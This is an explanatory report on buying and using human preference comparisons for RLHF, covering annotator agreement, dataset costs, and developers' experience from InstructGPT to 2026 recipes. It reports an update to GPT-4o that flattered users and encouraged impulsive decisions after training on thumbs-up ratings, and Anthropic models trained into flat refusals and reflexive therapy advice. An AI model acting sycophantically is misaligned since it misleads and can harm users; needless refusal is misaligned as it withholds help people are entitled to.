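NVIDIA's datasets are the best public record of what it takes to raise agreement between annotators. The first, *HelpSteer* (2023), used about 200 annotators in the United States, with only one rating each response. Its successor, *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), used about 1,000, with at least three rating each response. If their helpfulness ratings differed by more than two points on a five-point scale, two more people rated the response. Responses had an average of 3.41 annotators, so about one in five needed the extra two.

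Agreement between annotators on helpfulness, measured by weighted κ, was 0.465 at first. It rose to 0.706 after NVIDIA clarified the instructions and the vendor removed unreliable annotators, with at least two people reviewing every annotation. NVIDIA then dropped the samples on which annotators still disagreed too much, about 10% of the total, which raised κ to 0.791.

These steps were expensive because the vendor and the researchers excluded about half of all ratings. The final dataset has about 64,000 ratings (three for each response in 10,681 pairs), so the vendor must have collected about 128,000, or about 12 per pair.

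Part of the rise in κ is automatic, because NVIDIA kept only the three ratings closest to each other. In a simple choice between two responses, at least three of any five annotators must pick the same one. Keeping three matching choices would give perfect agreement even if all five annotators had guessed.

HelpSteer3 uses the same filter with a six-point scale, from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), without a zero. Suppose five annotators answer −2, −1, 1, 2 and 3. The closest three scores are 1, 2 and 3, and the pair stays in the dataset because they differ by no more than two points. Its final score of 2 clearly favours the second response, although two of the five annotators preferred the first. Wang and colleagues report a κ of 0.89 after this filtering. A buyer can't tell from the filtered data how often annotators disagreed, and should therefore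 ask for every original judgement.

Two groups measured different effects on reward models. In NVIDIA's test, a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 reward model scored 66.1 on the RewardBench benchmark when trained on HelpSteer and 88.8 when trained on HelpSteer2. Liu and colleagues trained reward models on the same two datasets and got average scores of 61.7 and 63.6 across seven benchmarks. HelpSteer3 reached 68.2, but it has almost four times as many pairs as HelpSteer2. The two groups used different training methods, and NVIDIA's reward models learned from detailed ratings. The newer datasets also contain responses from better models, so neither test isolates the effect of repeated labels.

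If each annotator picks the right response 84% of the time, which corresponds to about 73% agreement between annotators, the majority of three is right 93% of the time, for three times the price. The team can get the same result for less by asking two annotators first and a third only when the first two disagree. This takes an average of 2.27 labels per pair instead of three.

For training data, labeling three different pairs once each is usually better than labeling one pair three times. When the responses are close in quality, the three separate pairs provide nearly twice as much information, according to the noise calculation used for sample sizes. Repeated labels are more useful in a test set, where each answer has to be reliable, and in a sample for finding careless annotators.

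### Screening and instructions

Removing careless annotators can double the price of the remaining labels. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) reports such a case, although its annotators didn't compare responses but decided whether the word "they" in a text referred to one person or several. The researchers had to disregard 23 of 41 crowdworkers (56%), and the remaining work cost $93.33 per 100 examples, compared with a nominal price of $40.98. This was 36% more than the $68.75 per 100 for carefully recruited local students, although the crowdworkers' nominal price was 40% lower than the students'.

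Attention checks are a cheap way to find such workers. *PlaylistEval* made one task in ten a question with an obvious answer and discarded all the ratings of anyone who failed one. At that rate, checks add about 11% to the cost of the real tasks, plus whatever the team pays for discarded work. The majority choice of the remaining workers matched the expected answer for 147 of the 152 pairs, but the study had no comparison group without checks, so it is unclear how much they contributed. Attention checks also catch only inattention, so a careful annotator who believes a false claim will pass.

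Detailed instructions helped Skywork's annotators, but the evidence is strong only for the full protocol, which included search engines and other tools. Reward models trained on the three subsets of data already differed by up to 0.6 points before the experiment, so the 0.4-point gain from plain human judgements could be due to chance. The 1.1-point gain from added notes isn't much larger than that initial difference, but the 3.2-point gain from the full protocol is. Liu and colleagues don't say how much longer annotators took when they followed the full protocol.

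How a vendor trains its annotators may also affect the labels. In HelpSteer3, Scale AI's annotators mostly said that one response was clearly better, while Translated's more often chose "slightly better". Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its annotators to give stronger judgements, but Translated's annotators also had easier prompts. A buyer that uses several vendors can separate the two explanations by sending some identical pairs to all of them.

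### Length, formatting and confidence

Annotators can favour features that have little to do with quality. Lambert lists several, including length, certain formatting, an attractive opening and agreement with the user, but gives no measurements.

In HelpSteer2, annotators rated each response's verbosity and helpfulness separately, and the correlation between the two was only 0.06, down from 0.26 in the original HelpSteer. The correlation between helpfulness and correctness was 0.94. Wang and colleagues conclude that wordiness influenced these annotators less. That is plausible, but the responses were also three times as long on average as in the original and came from better models, so length may simply have become a poorer sign of quality.

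Correlations across a whole dataset can also hide a bias toward the longer response within pairs. A team can check for this by counting how often annotators choose the longer response, both overall and individually. If one annotator chooses it in 80% of pairs and the others in 55%, that annotator's work needs review.

The evidence on formatting comes from reward models. RM-Bench tests whether a reward model can recognise the correct answer when the styles of the correct and wrong answers vary. INF-ORM, a 70-billion-parameter model, scored 92% in the easy setting but only 54% in the hard one, where style favours the wrong answer. The 8-billion-parameter model of Liu and colleagues scored 97% and 86.5%. Better-checked data seem to reduce the bias a great deal, but this doesn't show that human annotators caused the bias, because INF-ORM's training data also included AI labels.

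Sometimes the buyer asks for a particular style. HelpSteer3 instructed coding annotators to consider whether a program had enough comments and followed an established style guide. A model trained on these labels would probably write more comments, and a team that doesn't want them would do better with different instructions or data.

Confidence is harder to measure because HelpSteer2 has ratings for correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, but not for how certain a response sounds. Annotators who can't tell whether an answer is true may choose the one that sounds more confident, and repeated labels won't correct a mistake they share. Skywork's protocol required annotators to use a search engine for claims that needed checking. This is the most direct remedy available, but it's unknown how much it contributed to the 3.2-point gain.

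People may also reward a model for agreeing with them. One possible remedy, which Lambert traces to the researcher John Schulman, is to have one person write the prompt and another judge the responses. This makes live multi-turn conversations impractical, since the prompt writer would have to wait for someone else to choose a response before writing the next message.

### Annotators who use language models

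A buyer that pays for human judgements may receive some made by a language model instead. Interconnects warns that it is increasingly hard to guarantee that a vendor's data come only from people. It doesn't estimate how common this is, and vendors have little reason to publish an estimate.

When annotators use a language model to produce their labels, the buyer pays dollars for a label it could have produced itself for about a cent. The labels inherit the model's biases, so they can no longer serve as an independent check on AI feedback. The buyer may also unknowingly violate the model provider's terms.

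For HelpSteer3, NVIDIA prohibited annotators from using language models but encouraged them to search the internet. Both vendors took measures to enforce the rule, but Wang and colleagues don't describe those measures or say how many annotators broke the rule. The rule is also difficult to apply now that search engines show AI-generated summaries above their results.

Skywork took the opposite approach and let its annotators use language models under written rules, though they had to make the final decision themselves. In the relabelling test, labels made by people and language models together matched the original ones on 87% of objective questions, compared with 81% for people alone. On subjective questions, the rates were 77% and 76%. But the original annotators had also used language models, so some of the advantage on objective questions may come from both sets of labels repeating the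 same models' errors.

Letting annotators use language models openly under clear rules seems better than a ban that nobody can check, at least for questions with a factual answer. For matters of taste, the team gains almost nothing from the model and loses the independent opinion it is paying for. A team can look for hidden use by including pairs that popular models are known to get wrong. An annotator who repeats those errors much more often than others has probably consulted a model.

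### Labelling a small set

A project with 4,000 comparisons, which is within the range suggested for a single task, would cost $400 to $2,800 at Skywork's prices and about $5,200 at $1.30 each. At vendor prices it would cost $20,000 to $80,000, which is 10 to 20 times the amount in the computing estimates. Even $80,000 is far below a $500,000 contract, so a vendor that prefers large customers may not accept the job.

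A team of this size is often better off hiring its own annotators. At five minutes each, 4,000 comparisons take 333 hours, or about four weeks for four people working half-time, and cost $8,300 at $25 an hour. The team can sit with the annotators during the first few hundred pairs and correct the instructions the same day, instead of waiting for the next weekly batch.

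## What developers of deployed models report

A team with 4,000 comparisons will usually train once or twice, while the developers of widely used assistants have repeated the process for months. Some of the problems they encountered appear only after several rounds of training or after release. Their papers and incident reports are the best evidence of those problems and of what helped.

Developers' reports are weaker evidence that comparisons were worth the money. Companies mostly publish papers about models they released, so they seldom document projects in which they bought comparisons and gained nothing. Hugging Face's disappointing purchase is known because Lambert, who worked there, wrote about it. Developers also rarely publish what they paid, and few have tested whether a cheaper method would have done as well.

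Developers do not always report how much comparison data they used. Meta's Llama 3 paper explains the training in detail but gives only the share of comparisons in each category, not the total, so nobody outside Meta can work out what the labels cost. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of what developers disclose, describes how Meta used the comparisons for Llama 2 and finds no related information in later work. That finding seems too harsh if it covers the Llama 3 paper.

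### InstructGPT and losses on other tasks

For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI and chose them with a screening test. The SFT data covered about 13,000 prompts and the ranking data about 33,000, while PPO used another 31,000 prompts without labels. This was close to a single round of collection, since most of the ranked responses came from SFT models and only some from models already trained with PPO.

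Most prompts came from customers who had tried earlier versions on OpenAI's website, where they were notified that their data could be used for training. OpenAI had to remove near-duplicates and personal information, limit each user to 200 prompts, and put each user's prompts in either the training data or the test data, not both. The contractors wrote the prompts for the first model because no customers had yet tried an earlier version.

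After PPO, the model did worse than GPT-3 on several public tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French to English. Ouyang and colleagues call this loss an alignment tax. They reduced it by mixing ordinary pretraining text into PPO, so that training maximised

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{pretraining text}}\left[\log \pi_\theta(x)\right]$$

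The first term is the usual penalised reward. The second rewards the model for still predicting pretraining text well, and γ sets its weight. The mixture greatly reduced the losses, and the contractors liked the answers about as much as before. It takes extra computing, and a team that starts from somebody else's open model often doesn't have the original pretraining text. Such a team could try public web text instead, but should rerun its old tests either way.

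Ouyang and colleagues also tested a cheaper source of data by fine-tuning GPT-3 on two public collections of language tasks, FLAN and T0, using about a million examples from each. The contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers 78% of the time against the FLAN model and 79% against the T0 model. The free data were a poor substitute in 2022, mainly because their tasks had easily checked answers, while most customers wanted the model to write or brainstorm. For a team with a fixed budget, a more relevant test would be to have the same contractors write more example answers instead of ranking outputs. The paper's SFT baseline doesn't show how well that would work.

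Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on the choices of four-fifths of their contractors. The models predicted the remaining fifth's choices with 69.6% accuracy, slightly below the 72.4% for contractors in the training set. Replacing some annotators partway through a project should therefore do little harm if the replacements come from the same pool.

### Anthropic's assistant

The contractors for InstructGPT prioritized helpfulness when they labelled the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness when they judged the final models. Anthropic tried to train for both helpfulness and harmlessness from the start. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes about 162,000 comparisons, collected in three stages.

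| Source of the responses | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Early model, before reinforcement learning | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Best of several answers, usually 16, according to a reward model | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Models trained with PPO, updated roughly weekly for about five weeks | 22,000 | none |

The workers talked with the model and chose between two responses at every turn, which gave about four comparisons per conversation. If the crowdwork estimated to cost $1.30 to $1.55 per conversation also gave about four, each comparison cost less than 40 cents.

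Bai and colleagues selected workers by the quality of their writing, which was quick to check, and let them decide what "helpful" meant. Anthropic's researchers and these workers agreed 63% of the time. The workers often preferred responses containing web links that didn't work, although they were instructed to reward honesty.

A more serious fault was that the harmlessness data contained few examples of good answers to difficult requests. To explore how badly the model might behave, workers tried to provoke harmful answers and chose the more harmful of two responses at each turn. Training then treated the other response as the better one, which taught the model what to avoid. Flat refusals scored very well, and refusing is easier to learn than helping. Some models began to recommend therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure.

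Bai and colleagues partly fixed this by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning, which needed no new labels. For a full fix, they propose collecting harmlessness data in which workers choose the best response. That would mean paying for a new dataset, and in early trials some workers got confused when they had to provoke the model and then reward the safer answer. A team can check its own instructions for a similar fault with little work by reading a few dozen chosen responses of each type and asking whether it would want the model to write them.

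The weekly updates helped. To measure how much of the improvement came from fresh data, Bai and colleagues trained one model on 44,000 comparisons from the first stage and another on 44,000 drawn equally from all three stages. Workers clearly preferred the second model. Because the amount of data and the settings were the same, this is stronger evidence than developers' reports usually provide. But the workers had probably improved as the project went on, which may account for some of the second model's advantage.

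Later comparisons are also harder to learn from. The final reward model predicted the workers' choice in 74% of comparisons from the first stage, 70% from the second and 67% from the third, because two good answers are harder to tell apart than two mediocre ones.

Bai and colleagues used a test for over-optimisation that needs no extra labels. They split the comparisons in half and trained a reward model on each half. They then trained the language model against one reward model and scored its answers with the other. The two models' scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples, after which the reward model used in training gave higher scores than the other. A team running PPO can stop near the point where the scores diverge. The test can miss errors that both halves of the data share.

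### Llama 2's weekly batches

Meta collected almost nine times as many comparisons for Llama 2. According to *Llama 2* (2023), annotators made 1,418,091 comparisons in weekly batches, and Meta added about 1.5 million from public datasets to train its reward models.

Meta stopped buying example answers after collecting 27,540. Its researchers closely examined 180 of them and found that the supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model's own answers were often as good as the human-written ones, so they shifted their effort to preference comparisons. The check was small, but any team can repeat it in a day or two before ordering more example answers.

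Meta's main obstacle was keeping the reward model up to date, since its accuracy could fall quickly on responses from each improved chat model. Meta therefore collected comparisons on the latest chat model before each new round of tuning. It also kept 1,000 comparisons from every batch as a test set, which can show whether accuracy is falling on recent responses.

Meta released its chat model after five rounds of RLHF. Most rounds used rejection sampling, in which the model generates several answers to each prompt, the reward model scores them, and the model trains on the highest-scoring answer as in SFT. Meta added PPO on top only after the fourth version. It sampled answers from the 70-billion-parameter model alone and trained the smaller models on them, so it didn't have to repeat the sampling at each size.

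Meta trained the third version only on answers from the version just before it, and the model became worse at some skills, including writing rhyming poems. Meta then added the best answers from all earlier versions and reports a considerable improvement, but gives no figures. Keeping old answers costs almost nothing, so a team that trains in rounds should store them, along with a few prompts for every skill it cares about.

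Meta also found that a single reward model performed poorly at scoring both helpfulness and safety, a conflict Anthropic had encountered too. Meta therefore trained a separate reward model for each, which doubled the number to train and run.

Many of the comparisons carried little information. The helpfulness reward model matched the annotators' choice on 80.7% of pairs where they rated it significantly better, but on only 54.7%, close to chance, where they rated it negligibly better or were unsure. Average accuracy was still rising with each batch when collection ended, which Meta took as a sign that more annotation would help. Meta also assumed that a better reward model leads directly to a better chat model, other things being equal, but the experiments and theory described earlier give reasons to doubt that.

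### Llama 3's six rounds

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds of post-training. Each began with new comparisons between responses from two models, which were trained on different data so that their responses would vary. Meta then trained a reward model on every comparison collected so far and used it to pick the best of 10 to 30 answers per prompt. It used those answers for supervised fine-tuning (SFT), then applied direct preference optimization (DPO), mainly with the latest comparisons. The best models from one round supplied responses for the next.

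Generating 20 answers per prompt and scoring them with a reward model the same size as the chat model takes about 13 times as many operations as supervised fine-tuning on the best answer.

Because of its experience with near-ties in Llama 2, Meta trained Llama 3 only on pairs that annotators had marked "better" or "significantly better", so it paid for labels on closer pairs that it never used. For some prompts, annotators also edited the chosen response to improve it. These prompts then had three ranked responses, with the edited one first, and the data could include answers better than any the model had written.

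Meta tried PPO but chose DPO, which it found needed less compute for large models and performed better, especially on tests of following instructions. Meta doesn't give scores for this comparison. The finding conflicts with experiments in which PPO did slightly better, but those used much smaller models, and Meta trained in repeated rounds, which gave DPO relatively fresh data.

Meta made DPO more stable with two changes. It left formatting tokens, such as the marker that ends a response, out of the DPO loss. Both responses in a pair contain these tokens, so the loss would otherwise raise their probability in one response and lower it in the other. Meta suspects that this conflict caused some models to repeat themselves at the end of an answer or stop abruptly. It also added the SFT loss on the chosen response, with a weight of 0.2, to keep that response from becoming less likely.

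Meta used a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ for DPO, the same as for SFT on its largest models. Most guides recommend a much lower rate for DPO. The SFT loss that Meta added or the size of the model may have made the higher rate safe, so a smaller team would need to test it first.

Some of the cost went into producing responses worth comparing, an expense not included in the price of a label. To get good comparisons of code, Meta took a copy of the partly trained model and continued pretraining it on a trillion tokens, mostly code. It trained a similar specialist model for languages other than English.

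### Estimates of the whole cost

The best-known figures for complete programmes are estimates by Lambert, who didn't work on these models. Besides the $10 million to $20 million for Llama 2, Interconnects estimates that post-training cost well under $1 million for the first LLaMA, which had only instruction tuning, and more than $50 million, possibly much more, for Llama 3.1. These totals are mainly staff and data costs, but they also include computing.

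Lambert assumes that Llama 3.1 used about as much preference data as Llama 2. If so, most of the increase in cost came from a larger team and larger models, and little came from labels. He estimates that the team had about 200 people, who would cost $50 million a year at $250,000 each. Tülu 3 is also evidence that costs other than labels can be large, because Lambert estimates that the project cost more than $1 million even though it bought no human data.

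In *Q&A 3*, a question-and-answer session for his course, Lambert advises companies to assume that any meaningful training effort costs at least millions or tens of millions of dollars. That is far more than the labels and computing for a small DPO project, which come to less than $10,000. He was discussing when a company should train on its own records instead of placing them in the prompt, and probably had a sustained programme in mind. Staff are still the largest expense in a small project. Two engineers who each cost $200,000 a year would cost $100,000 for three months, about 12 times as much as 4,000 comparisons from the team's own annotators. Lambert's advice to build evaluations first is sound at either scale, since they may show that a better prompt is enough.

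### GPT-4o's sycophantic update

Companies with many users can collect judgements without paying annotators. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in the spring of 2025, and OpenAI let them rate responses with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In April it used those ratings in an update to GPT-4o that it withdrew within days.

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how OpenAI trained model updates. After supervised fine-tuning, the company used reinforcement learning, scoring each response with a set of reward signals for criteria such as correctness, safety and whether users liked the answer. Developers tested many small changes separately and then combined the promising ones. The April update combined changes to the use of feedback, memory and recent data, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

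OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday, April 24, and finished it the next day. The new version flattered people. It also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions, which is more dangerous when somebody asks about their health or a personal crisis. By Sunday the company had noticed a problem, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions placed before every conversation, to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

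In its early assessment, OpenAI believed that the combined changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User feedback probably added to the shift because people sometimes favour responses that agree with them.

A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose that the main signal gives a frank answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.7, while the signal from users gives them 0.2 and 0.9. If the feedback has weight w and the main signal 1 − w, the frank answer leads by

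$$(1-w)(1.0-0.7) + w(0.2-0.9) = 0.3 - w$$

The flattering answer wins once the weight on feedback exceeds 30%. These numbers are invented because OpenAI hasn't published its weights. Testing changes separately can also mislead. If the frank answer starts with the same lead of 0.3 and each of three changes reduces that lead by 0.12, the frank answer still wins after any one change alone but loses after all three.

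OpenAI had tested the update before release. Its standard evaluations, run without users, generally looked good, and the small group of users who got the new model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but no hands-on tester explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but no evaluation in the release process measured it. The company gave more weight to the evaluation and A/B test results than to the testers' impressions, and released the model.

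The A/B test was a weak check on this change because OpenAI judges such tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that had helped train the model. A model trained to win users' approval should do well on a test that measures approval, whether or not its answers are better.

In its first statement, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give long-term satisfaction much more weight. The later account added changes to the release process:

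- Problems of behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, can block a release even when the metrics look good.
- Sycophancy has its own evaluation.
- Testers' impressions count for more in the final decision.
- Some updates go first to volunteers who want to give direct feedback.

OpenAI published these plans within a week of the rollback. They are good evidence of what the company thought it had missed, but they don't show how well the new process has worked.

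### What free feedback costs

OpenAI paid nothing for thumbs-up ratings, but using them added evaluations, testing stages and the risk of a failed release. A smaller company would have to do similar work with fewer people.

As with AI labels, collecting more user ratings doesn't remove their bias. The average of millions of ratings still reflects what people like at the moment they click, and users who click may differ from those who don't. Comparisons from paid annotators can have the same bias towards agreeable answers, but a team can tell those annotators to check facts and ask them why they chose a response, which it can't do with anonymous users.

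A thumbs-up or thumbs-down also rates a single response rather than comparing two responses to the same prompt. KTO can use these ratings directly, as can a reward model that predicts approval, but DPO needs pairs. To collect pairs, a company has to show users two answers side by side, which doubles the cost of generating a reply and interrupts the conversation.

Measuring longer-term satisfaction slows training. If a team waits 30 days to see whether users are still satisfied, each round takes at least a month, and by then the feedback is about an old version of the model.

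To guard against the failure that OpenAI met, a company could write 200 prompts in which a user states something false or proposes a bad plan, and have two people compare the old and new models' answers to each. At five minutes per comparison and $25 an hour, the judging would cost about $830. The judges should not be the users who asked, since they are likely to enjoy being agreed with.

### Training on user behaviour in other products

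Meta has trained chat characters on engagement, a measure of how much people use the product. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes 15 generations of models for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, starting from Llama 3.1. Meta used both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to train on internal data and real conversations. Reward models estimated how engaging a response would be. Between July 2024 and April 2025, Meta compared newly deployed models with a baseline in seven-day A/B tests.

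Meta reports that seven of eight new models increased engagement. If none had any real effect, a result this good would occur about 3.5% of the time, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The largest gains were 8.8% in breadth of engagement and 19.4% in depth. Meta also measured instruction following, which matters because it doesn't depend on users enjoying the conversation. It rose from 59.2% to 84.8%, while violations fell from 26.6% to 5.8%.

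The result shows that a company can repeat this kind of training many times without severely degrading the model. It doesn't establish that users were better off, because the test lasted only seven days and a flattering character could also keep people talking. Few companies have enough traffic to detect a change of a few percent in a week.

Airbnb is large, but its customer support project is closer to what most companies would attempt. In *Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), support staff gave feedback while they helped customers. They chose between two suggested replies and recorded whether they used a suggestion and why. They also marked whether the help articles the system found were relevant, and noted when information they needed was missing. This cut the time between retraining rounds from months to weeks.

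In a pilot with staff in the United States, the helpfulness of the replies rose by 8.4% and the rate at which staff adopted them rose by 4.5%. Article retrieval improved more. Precision, the share of the top eight articles that were relevant, rose by 14.8%, and recall, the share of relevant articles that appeared among the top 75, rose by 11.7%. Because the four kinds of feedback arrived together, the pilot's results don't separate the effect of the comparisons from that of better articles. For a support system, fixing the search may well be cheaper, and it doesn't require preference fine-tuning.

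Labels from support staff have clear advantages over thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings from customers. Staff know the company's rules, and they have a reason to reject a pleasant reply that is wrong, because they have to deal with the result. Each label takes working time, however. If a choice adds 20 seconds for someone who earns $18 an hour, it costs 10 cents, the same as the lowest published price for a comparison. It also covers a real request and a current response, which a bought dataset may not.

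### Where comparisons remain in 2026

Leading developers still pay for human judgements, but seem to rely on them less. At the start of 2025, Interconnects reported that all the frontier laboratories used human data in parts of their post-training, for both training and evaluation. In Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers* (June 2026), Lambert guessed that some human preference data remained and that synthetic data played a much bigger part. He said reward models still exist but are no longer the main target of reinforcement learning.

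Public recipes support this, as far as they go. The table combines the survey by Lambert and Timbers with their recorded discussion.

| Model | Training after pretraining |
|---|---|
| MiMo Flash V2 | SFT, about six specialist models, distillation into one |
| Nemotron 3 Super | Three rounds of reinforcement learning with automatic checks, one for software engineering, then RLHF |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | SFT, then two rounds of distillation from more than ten specialists |
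| GLM-5 | SFT, then reinforcement learning for reasoning, for agents and for general use |
| Kimi K2.5 | SFT, then reinforcement learning on text and images together |
| MAI-Thinking-1 | Three specialists trained with reinforcement learning, SFT on their outputs, more reinforcement learning |

Only one of these outlines includes RLHF by name. Timbers says the Nemotron 3 Super paper shows very large gains from that stage, and he suspects that some developers dropped it because of fashion, without testing rigorously. His account is second-hand and gives no scores, but it is a reason not to conclude that comparisons no longer help just because other recipes omit them.

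Training may also include comparisons that an outline of it doesn't show. The specialModels for MiMo Flash V2 went through older kinds of post-training before distillation, and one of them covers safety, which is hard to check automatically. If that specialist was trained on comparisons, the final model learned from them indirectly. The general stage of GLM-5's training could use them too. Motif 3 is a clearer case, since it uses preference-based rewards for document quality.

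By 2024, automatic checks had begun to replace human judgement of code. Code made up 7% of the human comparisons for Llama 3, and general English made up 82%. Meta generated about a million programming conversations in which software checked each solution for errors and ran tests on it, which would have taken an annotator much longer. When a solution failed, the model tried to repair it. About 20% of the solutions were wrong at first but passed after correction.

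Developers can use rubrics for work that software can't fully check. A rubric is a written list of criteria that a judge, usually a language model, applies to a single response. Meta filtered code answers for Llama 3 with a simple rubric that gave one point for correctness and one for style, and at first kept only answers that earned both. The model got worse, mainly because few answers to the hardest prompts passed, so the filter removed those prompts from the training data. Meta then revised the answers to some difficult prompts until they met the criteria. A team that filters answers with a rubric should also check which prompts it removes.

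Distillation shifts the work to training each specialist and keeping the specialists compatible. For Nemotron 3 Ultra, NVIDIA found that it couldn't simply combine specialists that had gone through very different training. It had developed the specialists and the final model in parallel, and thinks their SFT data had led them to reason differently. A company with ten teams can divide the work by subject, but a team of three would probably spend most of its time coordinating between models.

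DPO has also nearly disappeared from the leading recipes, apart from Olmo 3. Lambert suggests that it helps most when the SFT data come from other companies' models, because those answers differ from what the model being trained would write, and this leaves faults that DPO can fix. Developers who generate SFT data with their own models have fewer such faults to remove. He still expects DPO to work for teams building a first recipe with limited compute, which describes most teams that would consider it. His explanation is a hypothesis that none of the recipes in the table tests.

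Developers' reports can disagree even on small settings. According to Timbers, the papers on GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5 both recommend changing the sampling temperature, which controls how random the model's answers are, during reinforcement learning, but one lowers it over time and the other raises it. Each schedule worked within its developer's own recipe, so a team that wants to copy either one would have to test it on its own model first.
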